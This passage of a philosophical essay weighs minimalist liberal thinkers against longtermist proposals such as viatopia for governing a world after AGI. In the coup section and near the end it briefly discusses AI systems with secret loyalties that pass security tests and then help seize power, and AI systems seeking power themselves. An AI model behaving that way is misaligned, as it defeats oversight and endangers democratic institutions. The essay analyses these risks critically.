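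Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a society could still have a serious flaw that nobody in it notices. Its people might be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, their friendships and achievements use up resources that could have supported far more bliss. If other things matter too, a world full of blissful minds that never learn or choose anything has lost almost everything of value. The society might also be too small. A galaxy of flourishing people could be worth billions of times more than one solar system, but those in the solar system would not miss people who never existed.

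Their historical evidence is that most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjection of women or brutal punishments, often without seeing that these were wrong. They think factory farming may be a present-day case, since it makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year. But these are all evils, and Shklar's advice to ask the likeliest victims might have exposed several sooner. The history is good evidence that people overlook great evils but weaker evidence that they overlook great goods, and the argument against minimal aims depends on the latter.

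### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, which would explain how one flaw could remove so much of that value. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from zero to one, and a society scores one half on all of them. It achieves one thirty-second, or about 3 percent, of the possible value, although its average score of one half sounds mediocre but acceptable.

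Raising one factor to its maximum would double that to about 6 percent. Making it more likely that anyone survives does much less. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, the expected value is 2.5 percent, and raising the chance to 90 percent increases the expected value by only an eighth, to about 2.8 percent.

Uneven scores do not help much. If each factor varies independently and every score is equally likely, the average future is again worth about 3 percent of a perfect one, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 3.4 percent. Even a future better than 999 in 1,000 others is worth only about 48 percent. The society that scores one half on all five factors is worth only about 6.5 percent as much as that future.

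In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares ensuring survival with improving the future if we survive. He supposes an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 2 percent of the best feasible value, and perfecting the future would gain 72 percent, or 36 times as much. But nobody can do either completely, so a government can't use the ratio to decide where to spend its next million dollars. MacAskill accepts that improving a good future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe, so he ranks the two as roughly equal priorities.

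Even if most possible futures score low, people might still reach one that scores high by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

The multiplication can also support starting with evils. Suppose a society scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, its treatment of people in custody. Its total is about 6.6 percent. Raising the lowest score by 0.1 doubles the total, while raising one of the others by 0.1 brings it only to 7.3 percent. As long as cruelty is what holds a society back, putting cruelty first, as Shklar does, also raises the total most. Once cruelty is rare and the lowest score is for something like knowledge or diversity, raising that score helps most, but a rule against cruelty doesn't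 cover it. Berlin's advice also didn't cover what countries should do once they had ended their intolerable wrongs.

### A cautious policy and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how much a future is worth. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a coin toss between the best one and human extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Few people would risk common-sense utopia on that coin toss, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitive. They reach it by asking what different theories of value imply.

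On some theories, value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Other theories set an upper limit on value, which makes size matter much less. But if such a theory counts good and bad things separately, one star system's worth of suffering could remove more than half the value of a civilization that filled every reachable galaxy.

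This last kind of theory supports putting evils first, since in a rich enough civilization almost the only remaining task would be to eliminate them. But eliminating evils is a far more ambitious goal than Shklar's. She expected governments to keep producing some cruelty for as long as they had police and prisons, and she wanted to restrain it.

The theories also disagree about risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious policy with an ambitious one. The cautious policy has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia.

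On the scale used here, a near-best future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the dystopia −1. On a theory that limits both how good and how bad a future can be, common-sense utopia might be worth 0.8, so the cautious policy scores 0.77 and the ambitious policy 0.60. On a theory without limits, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing, so the cautious policy scores 0.05 and the ambitious policy 0.60. On a third theory, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad, the ambitious policy scores about −999 if the dystopia is worth −10,000.

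Someone unsure which of these theories is right has to weigh them against one another, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that reasonable ways of doing this give opposite answers. Shklar and Margalit would choose the cautious policy without calculating, because they would not accept a one in ten chance of dystopia in exchange for a better kind of happiness. That seems a sensible response to so much uncertainty about the theories. MacAskill's view is compatible with this response, since he accepts that people can have good reasons not to gamble with other people's lives, even for an outcome worth hoping for.

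### Viatopia

MacAskill's own proposal is to aim for viatopia, an intermediate stage in which society is on track for one of the best possible futures even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He sets out the idea in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works. He compares society's position to that of a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but does know that a good education will keep her options open.

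MacAskill rejects utopias because each generation has designed perfect societies that its descendants found appalling, and he expects ours would be no better. He sees much merit in what Popper called piecemeal engineering, dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time, but he rejects that too. He thinks advanced AI will bring many huge problems at once, and governments will need some way to choose among them, for example between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first.

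This objection applies to Niebuhr, who told communities to walk warily and test one experiment before trying the next. A fast transition might not allow time for that. Shklar has a partial answer, because a government could use a ranking of evils to decide which problems to take up first. The ranking would not settle MacAskill's example, though, since people will die of curable diseases if governments wait too long, and acting too soon may lead to a deadly catastrophe.

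MacAskill adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want, to describe viatopia without specifying a destination. Whatever its goals, a society would benefit from material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also need ways to choose its direction, and MacAskill suggests keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time, helping people realize what they value, and making all of this stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

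Shklar would notice that the list contains no ban on cruelty. A rich, peaceful and scientifically advanced country with excellent public debates could still beat people in its police stations. MacAskill calls the list provisional, and in *Better Futures* he includes concentrated power among the dangers worth working on, so he could easily add some of her safeguards. She would find his wish for stability harder to accept, because a government convinced that it had reached viatopia would have a respectable reason to treat its critics as a threat to what it had achieved.

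Charbel Raphael, responding to the idea on an online forum, suggests keeping viatopia as a shared direction while small societies try out their own visions and a "protopia budget" pays for the most pressing problems. Protopia is the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for piecemeal improvement. The compromise is reasonable, but people would still have to decide how large the budget should be, which is much of what MacAskill and those who put evils first disagree about.

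One possible form of viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill had earlier promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. In a long reflection, a society that has made itself safe from calamity takes time to debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be like. Niebuhr would have expected the debate to favour its organizers, since somebody has to choose the participants, decide which arguments go on the record, and declare the debate over. If self-interest taints everyone's reasoning, a few more centuries could also give each side time to refine its excuses. People should still reflect, but Niebuhr's argument is a good reason not to give any one process the final say.

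### Choosing institutions instead of outcomes

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think MacAskill and others who write about the far future pay too little attention to institutions. They argue that choosing institutions likely to find good futures matters more than imagining the best one. They recommend markets under democratic government, even for a civilization that spreads across many planets.

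Goldstein and Salib mainly draw a comparison with Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and concluded that only a radical break could prevent a crisis. Liberal countries instead produced the welfare state and much higher wages, through steps nobody could have planned in advance. Goldstein and Salib suspect that people who predict disaster from advanced AI are making the same mistake.

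One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy comes from selectorate theory, which explains government spending by the number of supporters a leader needs. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion to spend in a country of ten million adults. If he needs the loyalty of only 1,000 generals and officials, he can give each of them $1 million and keep nine tenths of the money. A president who needs five million votes could give each voter only $2,000, even if he gave away the whole sum. Roads and schools that benefit everybody are a cheaper way to win them over. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change after AGI, as long as leaders still need votes.

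Democracy also corrects errors. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, because they can see when things are going badly and remove the government. Niebuhr similarly defended democracy as a way of finding proximate solutions. Goldstein and Salib think this argument becomes stronger when nobody knows what to expect and a bad policy could last for a very long time.

But voters correct only the errors they notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about flaws that leave people content, and they add that future people might engineer their own preferences, or their children's, to be satisfied with very little. Shklar's approach also depends on complaints, since it begins with the sense of injustice. Margalit handles this case better because his test is whether people have a sound reason to feel humiliated, and a government could fail it even if it had designed its subjects never to mind. Even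 so, his test would not detect the lack of a good if that lack humiliated nobody.

Markets have a similar limitation. In standard economic theory, competitive markets without failures reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can meet that condition. Goldstein and Salib know this and rely on taxes and transfers to make the result acceptable, so their case for markets depends on voters being able to insist on redistribution.

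Goldstein and Salib do not expect today's institutions to survive unchanged. If every AI system had a vote, a company could outvote a city of 300,000 people by running a million copies of a program that shared its opinions. They suggest denying a vote to systems that merely do their owners' bidding, or capping AI systems' combined share of the vote. In an interview about the paper, Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, they call their view a null hypothesis, meaning that people should keep liberal institutions until someone shows that they no longer work.

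### The charge of illiberalism

Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that both sound liberal in the abstract but could require illiberal measures in practice.

Goldstein and Salib argue against viatopia using a numerical definition from a note by MacAskill, under which a society qualifies if its expected value is at least 50 percent of that of the best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group of people with good morals could try to seize power and end democracy. They would have a 20 percent chance of success, and success would put society on course for 50 percent of the possible value. Keeping liberal institutions would yield 45 percent for certain. The coup is worth only 10 percent in expectation, but it is the only option with any chance of reaching viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not certain whether MacAskill's idea implies attempting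 the coup or keeping liberal institutions.

He has a good reply. Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote that 50 percent is not a special threshold, and that going from 10 to 20 percent is worth as much as going from 45 to 55. Someone who believes this would not give up 35 percentage points for a chance to cross that threshold.

The example raises a harder problem for Goldstein and Salib. They defend liberalism because they expect it to produce the most value. If the group had a 60 percent chance of success and would reach 90 percent of the possible value, the coup's expected value would be 54 percent, compared with 45 percent for liberalism, so their standard would favour the coup. They could answer that nobody can know such numbers and that people who seize power usually turn out worse than they promised. Shklar and Niebuhr would agree. But Shklar would refuse even if the numbers were right, because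 she allowed cruelty only to prevent greater cruelties, not to give everyone else a better future. MacAskill says he does not recommend maximizing the good by any means whatever, although he leaves it to others to say which means are unacceptable.

The charge against the long reflection is that a society would have to stop growing to finish reflecting before it changed beyond recognition. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, and that growth would transform society long before a 200-year reflection was over. Goldstein and Salib ask whether stopping growth would mean banning space settlement and the development of AI. On a milder reading of the proposal, free societies have already been reflecting for centuries, and it isn't clear what the proposal adds.

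In another version, a superintelligent AI does the reflecting in an hour. If its conclusions are very different from what people believe, either someone forces people to obey them or the AI has to argue for them in public like everyone else. Goldstein and Salib prefer public argument but doubt that the AI would persuade many people.

The growth argument only partly succeeds, because MacAskill wanted people to reflect before taking irreversible steps, such as locking in values or spreading to other stars. A society could postpone those steps while it kept growing and curing diseases. (A delay that also held back medicine would fail Margalit's test, since several generations would stay ill for the sake of later ones.) But postponing settlement for centuries would require an authority able to stop any country or company from launching, and Shklar would have feared that authority more than most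 of the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

A restriction can be liberal even if it protects people who do not exist yet. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt argues that people who care about the far future should be liberals, particularly when they are uncertain about facts and values. He accepts that this view can justify limits on living people, as when governments act against climate change, though he expects that what promotes freedom for present people will mostly promote it for future people too. On his argument, a temporary limit on settling other stars might count as liberal if it kept choices open for later generations and courts and voters could control whoever enforced it.

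### Whether value has one scale

All the percentages in this debate depend on a single scale, on which any two futures are equally good or one is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they leave out moral views that lack such a scale, and a note in the collected edition of their essays calls the scale a "very substantive assumption". Berlin denied that such a scale exists. If two excellent futures are incommensurable, neither has to be the best, and it may be impossible to express a third future's value as a percentage of the best.

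The multiplication also treats the factors as largely independent, whereas Berlin thought that great goods often conflict. Suppose that liberty and equality both score one half, so their product is one quarter. If a reform raises liberty to one but lowers equality to one quarter, the product stays the same. If the two scores always have to add up to one, their product is greatest when each is one half. So even under multiplication, the best result when goods conflict can be a compromise in which neither is complete. Berlin would have liked this conclusion but not the calculation, because it depends on someone deciding what counts as half of liberty.

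Much of the case against minimal aims holds without the scale. A future is worse if it lacks a great good and has gained nothing in exchange. If people stopped making music, or designed their children never to want friends, they would lose something Berlin would have counted as a good, even if nobody suffered or complained. Pluralists therefore have their own reason to worry about a society that is safe but narrow.

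They cannot say, however, that doubling one factor does more good than raising the chance of survival by ten points. They can say that all human goods depend on someone being alive to pursue them, so people who rank liberty, knowledge and friendship differently still share a reason to prevent extinction. Those people share no such reason to improve one good at the expense of another. There is therefore a stronger reason to protect survival than MacAskill's factor of 36 suggests, though not an unlimited one.

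### What a permanent minimum would waste

Suppose AI has raised a country's average income from $4,000 a month to $40,000, while the benefits office still pays $900 a month to people who cannot work. That is enough for food and a room at current prices. The staff are courteous, and the police leave everyone alone. The government has not become cruel, and its institutions humiliate people no more than before.

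By Niebuhr's standard of love, the country has become worse by doing no more than before, because helping a stranger now requires a far smaller sacrifice from the average citizen. A payment that was a decent compromise when the country was poorer would be stingy now that it is richer, and a government that stopped at the minimum would waste much of what its new wealth made possible. On this point Niebuhr is closer to MacAskill than to anyone who would be satisfied once the worst had been avoided.

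Niebuhr would not have accepted that a society can be relied on to keep improving. He thought that each increase in human power also gives people new ways to dominate one another, so improvement never guarantees further improvement.

Goldstein and Salib's account of Marx's mistake also leaves out a point Niebuhr would have put first, that wages rose partly because workers could organize and stop production. In the wage settlement described earlier, the workers got $25 an hour because the plant could not run without them. If machines could run it, a strike would cost the owners nothing, and the workers would have only their votes. Goldstein and Salib think votes would be enough to secure generous redistribution. But they accept in their interview that AGI could make autocracy more competitive, since a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need human supporters. If it did,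 liberal institutions would need protection before anyone could rely on them to find a better future.

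## Four post-AGI situations judged by each position

Niebuhr, Shklar, Margalit and Berlin do not discuss AGI in their main works. Their verdicts on it are therefore inferences from what they wrote about kings, police forces, welfare offices and revolutions, except in the few cases where a named writer has already drawn the conclusion.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the arrest of the judges who confirmed the result. The arrests take 400 officers, each with only a 1 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 400 obey is less than 2 percent. Real officers watch one another, so the chance could be much higher, but a president who relies on people can never be sure they will obey. Four hundred robots running the same program would probably all obey or all refuse, and whoever controls the program would decide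 which.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes several ways a small group could exploit this. Leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. Officials could also keep the best systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to take over.

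Democracy could also decay without a coup. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, recalls that European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and factories, and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. Once machines do the work and the policing, neither reason remains, and elites have no incentive to pay for schools or a basic income.

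Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, payroll and purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow its food and clean its house, it no longer buys or sells much that a government could tax. It also depends on other people less than a feudal lord did, since even he needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, and had obligations to them in return.

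Carvalho presents this as a worst case, not a forecast, and he may put too much weight on economic dependence. Slave owners depended on their slaves' labour but gave them no rights. European workers did better because employers needed them, they could refuse to work, and the soldiers facing them might refuse to shoot. Replacing human soldiers may therefore matter more than replacing human workers.

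A society can also fail in the opposite direction. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that liberty exists in a narrow corridor between a despotic state that overpowers its society and an absent state that cannot keep order or protect rights. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by letting a government watch everyone and leaving decisions to very few people, or by spreading so quickly among private groups that the government could no longer control them.

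Niebuhr would have recognized both dangers. He would not let anyone command such systems unless a rival could resist, and he would want a government strong enough to keep the rivals from fighting. Courts, legislatures and regional governments might each need systems of their own. But his examples are mostly of groups, such as industrial workers, that already had some power and had to organize it. The night cleaners in the wage settlement had no bargaining power and got nothing. After full automation nearly everyone would be in the cleaners' position, and Niebuhr says little about how people with no power can create a balance of power.

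Shklar would think first of the man alone in the police cell. A human guard might take pity on him or tell a newspaper what happened, but an obedient machine would do neither. She would demand that no single official be able to command the machines and that a court approve each arrest before they make it.

Shklar's usual safeguards, such as independent judges, are not enough here, because somebody has to carry out what judges decide. If the president controls every machine that can open a cell, he can keep a prisoner locked up even after a judge orders the prisoner's release. The country therefore has to divide control of the machines as well as the authority to give orders. Shklar is less helpful when the state is absent, though in 1991 she included private agents among those who can intimidate people.

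Suppose the president succeeds and then governs mildly. He arrests nobody else, keeps the hospitals open and leaves people to their own affairs. *Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for a republican idea of liberty in AI, quotes Berlin's view that people are unfree to the degree that others prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. By that definition, the president's subjects have lost little. A republican such as Pettit would reply that they are already unfree, because the president could interfere with them whenever he liked. Berlin could still condemn the president, since he agreed with Constant that the amount of power matters more than who holds it. But Berlin wrote little about the institutions that would limit that power.

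Margalit comes closer to the republican answer. The citizens keep their homes and incomes only as long as the president allows it. Much like shopkeepers who pay protection money, they have lost control over their lives, so they have a sound reason to feel humiliated even if the robots are polite.

Suppose a country's president and the heads of its largest AI companies try to prevent all this by signing a voluntary accord. Each company agrees to set up internal controls and a board committee and to hire an external auditor, and the president names someone to oversee the accord.

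Shklar would welcome the auditor, because powerful organizations behave better when outsiders can see what they do. But the accord would not satisfy her. A company can abandon a voluntary agreement once it becomes expensive, and the agreement gives people harmed by the company's systems no right they can enforce in court. An overseer chosen by the president is also badly placed to restrain the president. Even if every company kept its word, internal controls would not stop a government from misusing systems it already had. She would want a law that binds the government too, with judges who can enforce it.

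### A generous administration

In a happier case, a decent government controls the machines. It pays everyone $6,000 a month, although nobody needs most people's work, and an automated agency decides 100,000 cases a year about surgery, housing and parole. When people decided these cases, they got 3,000 a year wrong. The agency gets 500 wrong, answers within a minute and is always polite.

The philosopher Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people can lose something even when an AI system decides correctly. She thinks a court that sends someone to prison for life owes them a judge who understands what the sentence will do to their particular life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and considers it part of the respect due to people simply as moral agents. In her view, an AI system cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't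 share human vulnerability.

Susienka thinks the people who hand over their decisions lose something too. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who believed that democracy depends on citizens feeling responsible for their society. A judge who passes sentences herself has more chance to doubt that the law is just than one who only reads out results. Bullock and colleagues raise a similar worry about "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could vote on their behalf. Even a twin that represented someone's interests correctly 99 percent of the time would leave that person with a smaller part in politics.

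Susienka doubts that having an official approve each result would be a useful compromise, because officials are under pressure to agree with the system. An official who had to sign 200 decisions a day would have about two minutes for each, so she would rarely overrule the system, but she would be blamed when it was wrong. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

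Her weakest argument is that AI systems judge people by statistics about others. Human officials with ten minutes per file also rely on generalizations, and an AI system that interviewed an applicant for three hours might learn far more. Bullock and colleagues describe American tax software that starts audits of people who claim a credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for it to check. Black single mothers are disproportionately subject to these audits. A more capable system could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

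The argument about responsibility is stronger, but if the agency gave all its cases back to people, they would make 2,500 more mistakes a year. Letting each applicant choose seems better. A patient who mainly wants the correct answer about her surgery could have the machine decide, and a prisoner who wants a person to hear him could go before a parole board. The government would have to keep training enough people to decide the cases of applicants who choose a human.

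Margalit would probably support the choice without always insisting on a human decision. He defended impersonal clerks because they have no reason to favour their relatives. A system that gives reasons and changes its decision after a good reply also meets much of Pettit's test, although Pettit was thinking of conversation with one's fellows. Margalit's demand for a reasonably meaningful occupation would be harder to meet, since neither the $6,000 nor pointless tasks would provide one.

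Niebuhr would look at the people who set the payment. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* he observed that the powerful are more willing to be generous than to grant justice, because generosity lets them display their power. If the owners of the machines choose to pay $6,000, they can see themselves as benefactors and later decide that $4,000 is enough. Niebuhr would want the recipients to have some power over the amount. Shklar would want a law that prevents any official from stopping someone's payments for criticizing the government.

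Both demands assume that people will notice when something is wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* contrasts the traditional liberal fear of the soldier at the door with a fear held by Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on democracy. He worried that people could become so comfortable that they lost their will without a tyrant having to break it. Shklar has little to say against this, because nobody in such a society is cruel or afraid.

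Berlin has more to say, especially about systems that guide people's choices. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes a system that predicts that a person who eats sensibly all day will give in to temptation at ten at night. It keeps every dish on the menu but presents them so that he is more likely to choose what he would choose if he were thinking clearly. If it also guided his choices about careers, investments and medical treatment, it could shape most of his life without removing any options, so his negative liberty would seem intact.

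Berlin warned against a misuse of positive liberty. People who want to be their own masters may come to see their desires as a tyrant inside them. A ruler can then claim to know what their better selves want, and say he is freeing them when he overrides what they actually choose. Every suggestion from an AI system that steers people towards what it calculates they really want relies on a similar claim. Berlin would demand that people be able to switch the system off and keep making choices it would steer them away from.

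### An adviser for every citizen

The government might also give each citizen an AI adviser. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang distinguishes advisers built around an existing doctrine, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, from personalized ones that help users decide according to their own values. A personalized adviser has to determine which of a user's values to follow, because the values she has lived by may differ from the ones she aspires to.

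Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, applied the liberalism of fear to this proposal. He worried that when power is unequal, someone could use the advisers to manipulate their users. Even an honest adviser has an advantage in an argument about what its user values, because it can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. He also feared that advisers would turn injustices into private problems for each user to solve by self-improvement.

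He proposed three political constraints: preventing domination comes before helping users with their aspirations, the public must be able to contest the norms the advisers follow, and advisers must recognize that some civic burdens cannot be tailored to the individual.

Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that a properly built adviser would take information only from its user, leaving companies and governments almost no way to influence it. On the 132 occasions, he thought strong evidence should be hard to resist, as it would be if thirty friends and relatives all remembered the same thing. He accepted the priority of preventing domination and, with some reservations about democratic control, the right to contest norms. But he opposed having advisers press civic duties on their users, because an adviser that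 pushed Shklar's beliefs on someone would no longer be personalized.

Lang treats how to make companies and states follow his design as a separate question. For Shklar it would be the main question, since companies and states are the ones with the power to cheat. His comparison of the AIs to thirty friends also leaves out that the AIs all run on one company's servers.

Lang's safeguard may even worsen the last problem Queloz raises. Suppose the heating fails in a public housing block, and 400 tenants each ask an adviser what to do. Each adviser hears from only one tenant, so it might sensibly recommend a warmer coat or a move without being able to discover that the other 399 have the same complaint. The tenants can still talk to one another, as Lang points out, but they have less reason to if each already has an answer. Shklar's politics begins with the victims' sense of injustice, so she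 would want advisers to suggest asking the neighbours, which seems a small civic burden even for a personalized adviser to suggest.

### Values that nobody can revise

In 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of an "eternal 1991", alluding to the apparent victory of liberal democracy at the end of the Cold War. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) reads the phrase as a claim that AGI will make this victory permanent. The paper objects that "eternal" leaves no room for the political struggle that Amodei treats as real and unfinished in the rest of his essay.

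Even permanent liberal democracy, which many people would welcome, would preserve only one generation's version of good values. In 1900, men alone elected nearly every national parliament. If those parliaments could have built their values into machines that ran the courts, police and schools, women might never have got the vote, however many people later changed their minds.

AI may also favour some values before anyone decides to make them permanent. Over the last two centuries, people who wanted to increase welfare and people who wanted to protect individual freedom have mostly supported the same reforms, including equal rights for women. The two aims diverge in extreme cases, and a powerful system that pursues one measurable goal can produce them.

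Suppose a country's governing systems maximize years of healthy life, and 30 of its 40,000 mountaineers die each year, losing 50 years each on average. A ban on mountaineering would save 1,500 years of life annually. The calculation leaves out what the mountains mean to the other 39,970 climbers. A legislature could correct this omission if it could still change the systems' goal. Developers could also help by working faster on technology that protects people's privacy and choices than on technology that makes people easier to manage.

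Machines can also enforce existing rules too well. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. It had learned to do this from human drivers, who often do it at empty junctions. Bullock and colleagues fear that perfect enforcement could lock in laws that people tolerate only because the police seldom apply them strictly. They add that perfect enforcement could expose bad laws and push legislatures to repeal them, but that benefit disappears if nobody can revise the rules.

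Berlin would object to any permanent ranking of values, even a liberal one, because he thought the balance between values needs constant repair. But he also wanted limits no government could cross, such as a ban on convicting people without a trial. A country could make these limits permanent without fixing how much liberty to give up for equality. The German constitution of 1949 does something like this. No amendment may change its guarantee of human dignity, but judges still argue about what dignity requires.

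Shklar might want to make the ban on cruelty permanent in the same way, but she would have trouble defining cruelty. As Hall pointed out, no definition can list the new forms of cruelty that will appear, and a system that worked from a list made in 2040 would ignore later ones. She would demand that new victims be able to complain and that somebody have the authority to answer them. She would probably also want people to be able to break the law. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society, a statement about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Perfect enforcement would have prevented some Americans from defying the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 and some juries from refusing to convict them.

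Niebuhr would see an extreme case of pride in a generation that claimed to settle values for good. People judge from their own place and time, and this generation would be forcing its descendants to judge from its own. He would demand that the order stay open to correction. But a majority could use that openness to cancel all future elections, so a society has to protect at least the means of correction from being voted away. Niebuhr's principle doesn't settle which means those are or who should guard them.

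The permanent order might also be decent by Margalit's standard when it begins, if it protects every nation and religion that exists in 2040. But if a new religion appears in 2070 and the system gives its members inferior citizenship, they have a sound reason to feel humiliated, and nobody can correct this. Margalit would therefore forbid freezing the list of protected groups. He has less reason to object to an order that humiliates nobody and only prevents people from improving it, unless living under their ancestors' instructions is itself a loss of control over their lives.

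### Machines as possible victims

A company runs 10,000 copies of an AI assistant. Each copy has spent years pursuing its own aims and revising them. The company wipes their memories every quarter to save storage, and the copies ask it to stop. Whether they have a valid complaint depends on what qualifies someone as a victim.

Philosophers usually ask whether such systems are sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start instead from Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which counts anyone as a full member of society if they have the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so a system that feels nothing could still be a person who makes claims on others. They also think sentience alone gives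 weak protection, since pigs get little of it even though nobody really doubts that they are sentient.

They do not believe current systems have the two capacities, and they think developers would probably have to build them into future systems deliberately. The capacities also have to last, so it is doubtful whether a copy that runs for only a few minutes could be a person.

If artificial persons existed, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would tentatively accept them as persons but rethink what persons owe one another, because machines differ so much from humans in how they continue to exist and why they cooperate. They prefer this to giving machines the same rights as humans, requiring sentience, or giving up Rawls's definition. The assistants, for instance, might need their memories protected but have no use for a right to a pension.

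Shklar's definitions of cruelty require pain. Her 1982 definition refers to a weaker being, which could include an animal or a sentient machine, while her 1989 definition refers to a weaker person or group. Neither seems to cover wiping the memory of an assistant that feels nothing, even if the assistant were a person in Rawls's sense. She might still object that the company was ending the assistant's power to make effective decisions about its life, but she wrote of that freedom as belonging to adults.

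Margalit's definition of humiliation depends on reasons rather than feelings, so it could apply to a machine without sentience. If the assistants are persons and respect themselves as such, they have a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured when the company treats them as storage. They also seem to have what Margalit called radical freedom, since they can reassess their aims. But his argument that humiliation is wrong because it is a kind of cruelty would not protect a being that cannot suffer. He also described humiliation as exclusion from the human community, so anyone extending his ban to machines would have to explain which community they belong to.

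Berlin's humanism gives priority to human beings, and he thought people can recognize one another's values because they share a common nature. An AI assistant with familiar aims, such as friendship or knowledge, might count as pursuing values too. One whose aims made no sense to anybody would be like the people Berlin imagined who worship trees only because they are made of wood. He offers little guidance on what anyone would owe such an assistant.

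Niebuhr would warn that people are poor judges of this question because they have a stake in the answer. A company that profits from the assistants has a motive to conclude that they are not persons. If machines could vote, a company might have the opposite motive, since it could make as many voters as it liked. Niebuhr would want someone without a stake to examine the question, but he would doubt that such a person exists. It is unclear whether his standard of love extends to machines, because he thought about sin and love in human beings, whose freedom comes with a mortal body.

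Shklar's advice to ask the most likely victims works badly here, because a company could train an assistant to insist that it is content, or to plead for its memories although it feels nothing and has no lasting aims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore want research into whether AI systems are acquiring the two capacities, alongside the existing work on AI welfare.

In the meantime, some precautions are cheap. If storing the memories costs $5 a month for each assistant, the company would spend $50,000 a month to avoid what may be a serious wrong. Someone who puts evils first might go further and ask developers not to build artificial persons until institutions can protect them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not demand a ban, but they want states and AI companies to decide deliberately whether to move towards or away from creating such persons.

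### Whether AGI would remove the premises

Each thinker had a reason for expecting only modest results from politics, and AGI might remove that reason.

Niebuhr's reason was human selfishness. An AI official need not seek promotion or favour relatives as a human official might, and Bullock and colleagues think AI systems might carry out a legislature's wishes more faithfully than people do. But somebody would still have to choose those officials' goals, and wealth would not cure the anxiety that Niebuhr thought made people selfish, since rich people can still fear death and envy each other. AI systems might also seek power themselves, because researchers do not yet know how to make them reliably pursue human interests. AGI could therefore reduce selfishness among officials while making the selfishness of those who direct them more dangerous.

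Shklar starts from unequal power, which AGI would probably make more extreme. Carvalho considers the possibility that AGI becomes cheap enough for anybody to run, which would weaken the leading companies. But a government would then need more power to prevent misuse. AGI might still remove part of the reason to fear that power. No government can ensure that all its human officials are reliably kind, but a government with well-built AI officials might come close. It would be harder to convince people that these officials are kind, because a system with a secret loyalty can pass its tests. Even kind officials would not protect people if somebody could change their instructions overnight.

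Margalit starts from people's dependence on institutions. That dependence would grow for people whose income, housing and medical care all came from one automated agency, and shrink for Carvalho's family with its own robots. If every household had such robots, people could feed and house themselves without relying on officials. They would still need courts to settle disputes and other people to accept them as members of society, so institutions could still humiliate them. A society where only the rich escaped this dependence might be worse than one where everyone shared it, because the most influential people would have little reason to keep the institutions decent.

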